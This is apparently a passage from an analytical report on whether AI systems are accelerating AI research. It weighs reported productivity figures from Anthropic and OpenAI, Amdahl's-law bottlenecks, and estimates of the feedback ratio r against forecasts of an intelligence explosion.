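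### What the agents can do

In September 2026 Anthropic published its own measure of how much of its AI research Claude does. Claude "led" 26 percent of the work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February, according to Mint's *Anthropic Reveals How Claude Leads 26% Of Its R&D Work*. Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a brief instruction while a person supervises. Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* reports that AI did at least large chunks of more than 90 percent of the research, but that Claude was not fully autonomous in any part that Anthropic measured. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that more than 30,000 agents were working at the company at any one time.

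Staff describe much larger gains. In informal polls in October, those using the best internal model estimated on average that AI made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. They had reported half that a few months earlier with an older model.

Amdahl's law gives reason to doubt the figure of 12. If people still do 10 percent of the work without AI, they can be at most ten times as productive, even if the rest takes no time. To be 12 times as productive, they would have to do no more than about 8 percent without AI and spend almost no time on the rest. Staff may have been counting extra work that they would never have bothered to do by hand.

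METR regards the polls as very weak evidence, because people answered them quickly and a company doesn't necessarily speed up when its individual employees do. It had already criticised an Anthropic staff survey in May 2026 for its small sample and the framing of its questions. In a 2025 METR trial, 16 experienced programmers believed that AI tools had made them about 20 percent faster, when the tools had made them 19 percent slower. AI tools have improved greatly since then, but that doesn't make people more accurate at estimating how much time they save.

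OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, says that the company had met its goal of an "automated research intern". The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. A follow-up published in November, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, estimates how often agents complete the tasks that researchers give them. In October, agents working without help completed 46 percent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March.

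Agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. Low success on some kinds of task limits the overall gain. Suppose a team divides its time equally between these two kinds of work, agents take no human time when they succeed, and people redo whatever agents fail at. People are left with 21 percent of the monitoring and 75 percent of the coding, or 48 percent of the original work, so the team gets about 2.1 times as much done. If agents became perfect at monitoring and no better at coding, the team would still get only about 2.7 times as much done.

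Long projects are harder still. If a project consisted of five tasks in a row and agents had a 46 percent chance of completing each, they would complete all five without help about 2 percent of the time. If a person corrected mistakes after each task, the same agents could save a lot of work. That may be why METR found that AI speeds up Anthropic's research mostly by assisting people, and could not yet contribute very significantly to the most important parts of model training by itself.

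Researchers also choose which tasks to give to agents, presumably favouring those they expect to go well, so the success rate on all research tasks is probably lower. However, the median researcher at OpenAI was using $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over 250 working days. OpenAI is unlikely to allow that much usage for work it considers worthless.

In another test, agents researched real questions and wrote papers on them, which were rejected by the researchers who had originally worked on those questions. This is a demanding standard, since those researchers may prefer their own approach. But it covers skills that a test with a correct answer leaves out, such as deciding which results matter and whether the evidence supports the conclusion. Agents can evidently do well on short, well-defined tasks without yet being able to do good research.

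### From faster researchers to faster research

Suppose an AI researcher spends a week designing an experiment and writing the code, and the experiment then runs for a week. If the researcher works ten times as fast, the cycle shortens from 14 days to 7.7, so research goes only 1.8 times as fast. The researcher could run ten experiments at once instead, but that takes ten times as much compute. The agents also use processors that could otherwise run experiments.

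A company also often has to see how one training run turned out before it can plan the next. Small, quick experiments may not show how a method will work in a large model, just as testing a molecule on cells may not show how it will work in patients. If the small experiments are a poor guide, running more of them adds little.

AI has sped up coding more obviously than any other part of research, and Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, has calculated what faster coding implies for research as a whole. Kwa observes that if the rest of the work is a strict bottleneck, total code output can rise only so much, however fast coding becomes. For example, if people spend half their time coding and coding becomes instantaneous, they can spend all their time on everything else, so they complete twice as many projects and need twice as much code. A company whose researchers wrote eight times as much code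 would be well past that twofold limit.

One possible explanation is that code can partly replace other work, as when a researcher tries ten versions of an idea instead of thinking hard about which is best. If coding and other work are equally important and each can partly replace the other, eight times as much code makes researchers about 2.8 times as productive (the square root of eight). The other is that much of the extra code has little value. In a comment on Kwa's post, one reader described testing more product ideas but finding good ones about as often as before. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with the assumptions, but the calculation is still useful because it shows that the amount of code is a poor measure of how much faster research has become.

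Cotra, who also works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, reasons in the opposite direction. She asks how much faster researchers must have become if the company's overall progress has doubled. Her answer has four steps:

| What speeds up | Assumption | Size of the speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Overall progress | METR's estimate | 2 times |
| Better algorithms | Training compute grows no faster than before, so algorithms must supply all the extra progress | 2 to 3 times |
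| Research labour | Labour and compute for experiments matter equally, so labour must rise by the square | 4 to 9 times |
| Research labour after several months | Faster progress has used up easy ideas sooner | About 10 times |

To double the total rate of progress, algorithms would have to improve three times as fast if they supplied half of the earlier progress, or 2.5 times as fast if they supplied two thirds. Cotra uses a slightly wider range because METR's estimate is uncertain.

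Cotra notes that ten times the labour is close to what Anthropic's staff report. That is mildly reassuring but weak confirmation, because METR gives the polls little weight and the labour required could easily be five or twenty times as much. If Anthropic also gave its researchers more compute for experiments, as Tadepalli thinks likely, they would have needed less extra labour. Better training methods could also account for half of METR's acceleration, in which case AI would need to have sped researchers up much less.

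The calculation nevertheless shows how much of the gain in researchers' speed fails to become faster progress. If Cotra is right, AI has let each researcher do ten days' work in one, but Anthropic's models have improved only twice as fast.

### Estimates of r for AI software

A positive feedback loop does not necessarily make growth accelerate. Once AI systems do all the research, progress accelerates only if the feedback ratio, r, is above 1. Forethought, an organisation that studies the possible effects of advanced AI, stresses that AI improving AI is only one of many positive feedback loops.

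Nobody has measured r directly for the AI systems of 2026. Economists and AI researchers estimate it from the history of similar software, by comparing how fast programs became more efficient with how fast research effort grew. In 2024 Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho, then at the research institute Epoch AI, estimated r this way at about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish and about 1.4 for computer vision. In 2025 Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of Forethought used a median of 1.2 for AI software in general, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. If every value in that range is equally likely on a logarithmic scale, r has about a 58 percent chance of being above 1.

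These estimates are far above the 0.3 for the American economy and well below the 5 that chips would have with λ at 1. They are rough because research effort is hard to count when academics, companies and hobbyists all contribute, and a small error in the growth of effort can move r from one side of 1 to the other. Past improvements in software also came mostly from people, whose skills may differ from those of AI systems.

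The amount of compute for experiments could matter as much as r. In the historical cases, researchers usually had better computers each year, but an intelligence explosion driven only by software would have to use roughly the computers that already exist. On Greenblatt's formula, doubling labour while research compute stays the same has only 55 percent of the effect, measured in doublings, of doubling both. This would reduce the estimate of 1.4 for computer vision to about 0.8. For progress to accelerate, r would have to be at least 1.8 before this adjustment.

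Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55 on labour is almost the same as the 0.57 implied by MIRI's thought experiment about faster-thinking researchers, though both numbers are educated guesses. Better algorithms could offset some of the loss by reducing the compute each experiment needs. How much depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from small models or have to test each idea at the size of the newest and largest ones.

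In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how far labour can replace compute. They used data on staff and compute at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to see how far the companies shifted towards whichever input became relatively cheaper. Economists express this as the elasticity of substitution. An elasticity of 0 means the company needs the inputs in fixed proportions, like drivers and buses, and 1 corresponds to a formula like Greenblatt's. Above 1, a large enough increase in one input can make up for any shortage of the other.

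Whitfill and Wu got opposite answers from the same data. In their main version, the elasticity was about 2.6, so vast numbers of AI researchers could make up for a shortage of compute. When they instead assumed that useful experiments have to grow in size along with the best models, the elasticity was about 0, and extra researchers would soon add nothing. With only four companies and eleven years of data, they could not determine which version is right.

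METR's finding is new evidence on this point. If research needed labour and compute in fixed proportions, and Anthropic had expanded its research compute no faster than before, AI labour could not have doubled the pace of progress. METR also saw no evidence that a bottleneck in algorithms, data or compute would stop further progress in the next 12 months. But it changed its view of the bottlenecks several times as it learned more, and it is not confident in this conclusion, the details of which Anthropic removed.

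### Why forecasters disagree

Cotra gives the fastest forecast, though she calls it naive. If AI speeds up research, and faster research soon produces AI that speeds it up further, simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Benjamin Todd, whom thezvi quotes, extrapolates from Anthropic's figures that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027 and do nearly all of it by the end of that year. Both forecasts hold only if the remaining work is no harder to automate than the work AI has already taken over. OpenAI's success rates suggest that some of it will be harder, since companies automate the easiest tasks first.

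In November 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier that year, he would have said superintelligence was most of a decade away. AI's rapid progress in mathematics was a major reason he changed his mind, because he thinks AI research shares the features that make AI good at mathematics.

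The comparison is strong for part of AI research. An agent can test whether a new algorithm trains a model to the same score with less compute, and it doesn't need patients, crops or a laboratory to do so. AI companies can therefore train models on their own research tasks, much as they train them on proofs. But a computer can check a proof cheaply in hours, while a full-size test of a new training method can take months and be very expensive. Researchers also have to choose which questions to ask, and in mathematics there is much less evidence that AI can do this than that it can solve problems. Patel's forecast depends on small, cheap experiments predicting the results of large ones well enough. If they do, AI research could soon follow the same course as work on the Navier–Stokes problem.

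Ramez Naam, a technologist whom Vinding places among those who see many bottlenecks to progress, estimates that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. That implies an r of only 0.1 to 0.2 today, below Davidson and Houlden's whole range. The gap could arise because people still do part of every research project, so improving the AI has a limited effect on the total and the loop is much weaker than it would be if AI did everything. Naam's estimate is a good reason not to expect today's loop to sustain itself. It would show that the loop never will only if the loop stayed about as weak once AI could do the remaining work. Amdahl's law suggests the opposite, because automating the last few tasks that hold up a process can speed it up far more than automating the first few.

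Erdil, who helped produce the estimates of r, is also more cautious than Patel. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate Patel hosted in November 2026, he gave about a 20 percent chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for the full automation of work is 2040. Erdil and Matthew Barnett argued in 2025 that research takes much more than abstract reasoning, and that an AI able to do all of a researcher's job could probably do most other jobs too. On that view, research can't be fully automated until AI has many separate abilities, each of which takes compute and data to develop. Erdil's forecast depends on those abilities continuing to arrive gradually. A rapid rise in agents' success at writing papers that experts accept would count against it.

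*When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, found no consensus among experts on whether AI progress is more likely to accelerate or to plateau. More data may not settle these disagreements soon, because people with different views of how AI research works can interpret the same figures differently. For example, someone who believes in strict bottlenecks can accept that Claude leads 26 percent of research and still predict that progress will stall at the part it can't do, while someone who doesn't can treat that figure as an early point on a steep curve.

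Governments or the companies could also interrupt the loop, which Chalmers considered one of the most likely defeaters of his argument. In September 2026 Amodei called for the industry to slow down. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules. METR found that Anthropic was still accelerating in October.

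### What a doubling of pace can show

If METR is right, AI labour already contributes substantially to AI research, and limits on people and compute did not keep progress at its old rate. That counts against the view that more or better thinking would achieve little because progress is limited by experiments. It doesn't show that r is above 1, because a large one-time increase in research effort also speeds up progress for a while.

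The idea production function gives a rough sense of how long that would last. Suppose AI software had been tripling in efficiency each year, and β, the strength of diminishing returns, is one half. A single boost from AI then doubles the pace of improvement, after which research effort grows as it did before. After one year, software would be improving 1.4 times as fast as it did before the boost, and after two years, 1.2 times as fast. The pace stays doubled only if AI's contribution keeps growing. Anthropic's models kept improving over the year and, by the company's figures, contributed more to research, but the company's spending on compute may also have grown.

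Suppose that AI takes over all the research while software is improving at this doubled pace, and that the number of AI researchers rises in proportion to software efficiency. The table shows the pace of improvement for three values of r, with β still at one half, relative to the pace at the moment of full automation.

| r | Pace after one year | Later course |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.28 | Doubles after about 2.3 years, then again after about 1.1 more |
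| 1 | 1 | Stays the same |
| 0.8 | 0.82 | Halves after about 4.6 years |

In the first row, an intelligence explosion is under way, but the second doubling of pace takes more than two years, much longer than in Cotra's naive extrapolation. In the last row, no explosion happens, but software still becomes about a thousand times as efficient before the pace halves. A larger r, or a larger gap between λ and β, would make the explosion much faster.

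After a year, the pace is 28 percent higher in the first row and 18 percent lower in the last. METR's plausible range for Anthropic, 1.3 to 3 times the old pace, is far too wide to detect that difference. Another year of similar measurements could therefore leave open whether r is above 1, even though that determines what follows. A second doubling within a year or so would be much easier to detect. It would be strong evidence of acceleration if compute for training and experiments had grown no faster than before, but outsiders can check that only if the companies publish how much compute they use for each.
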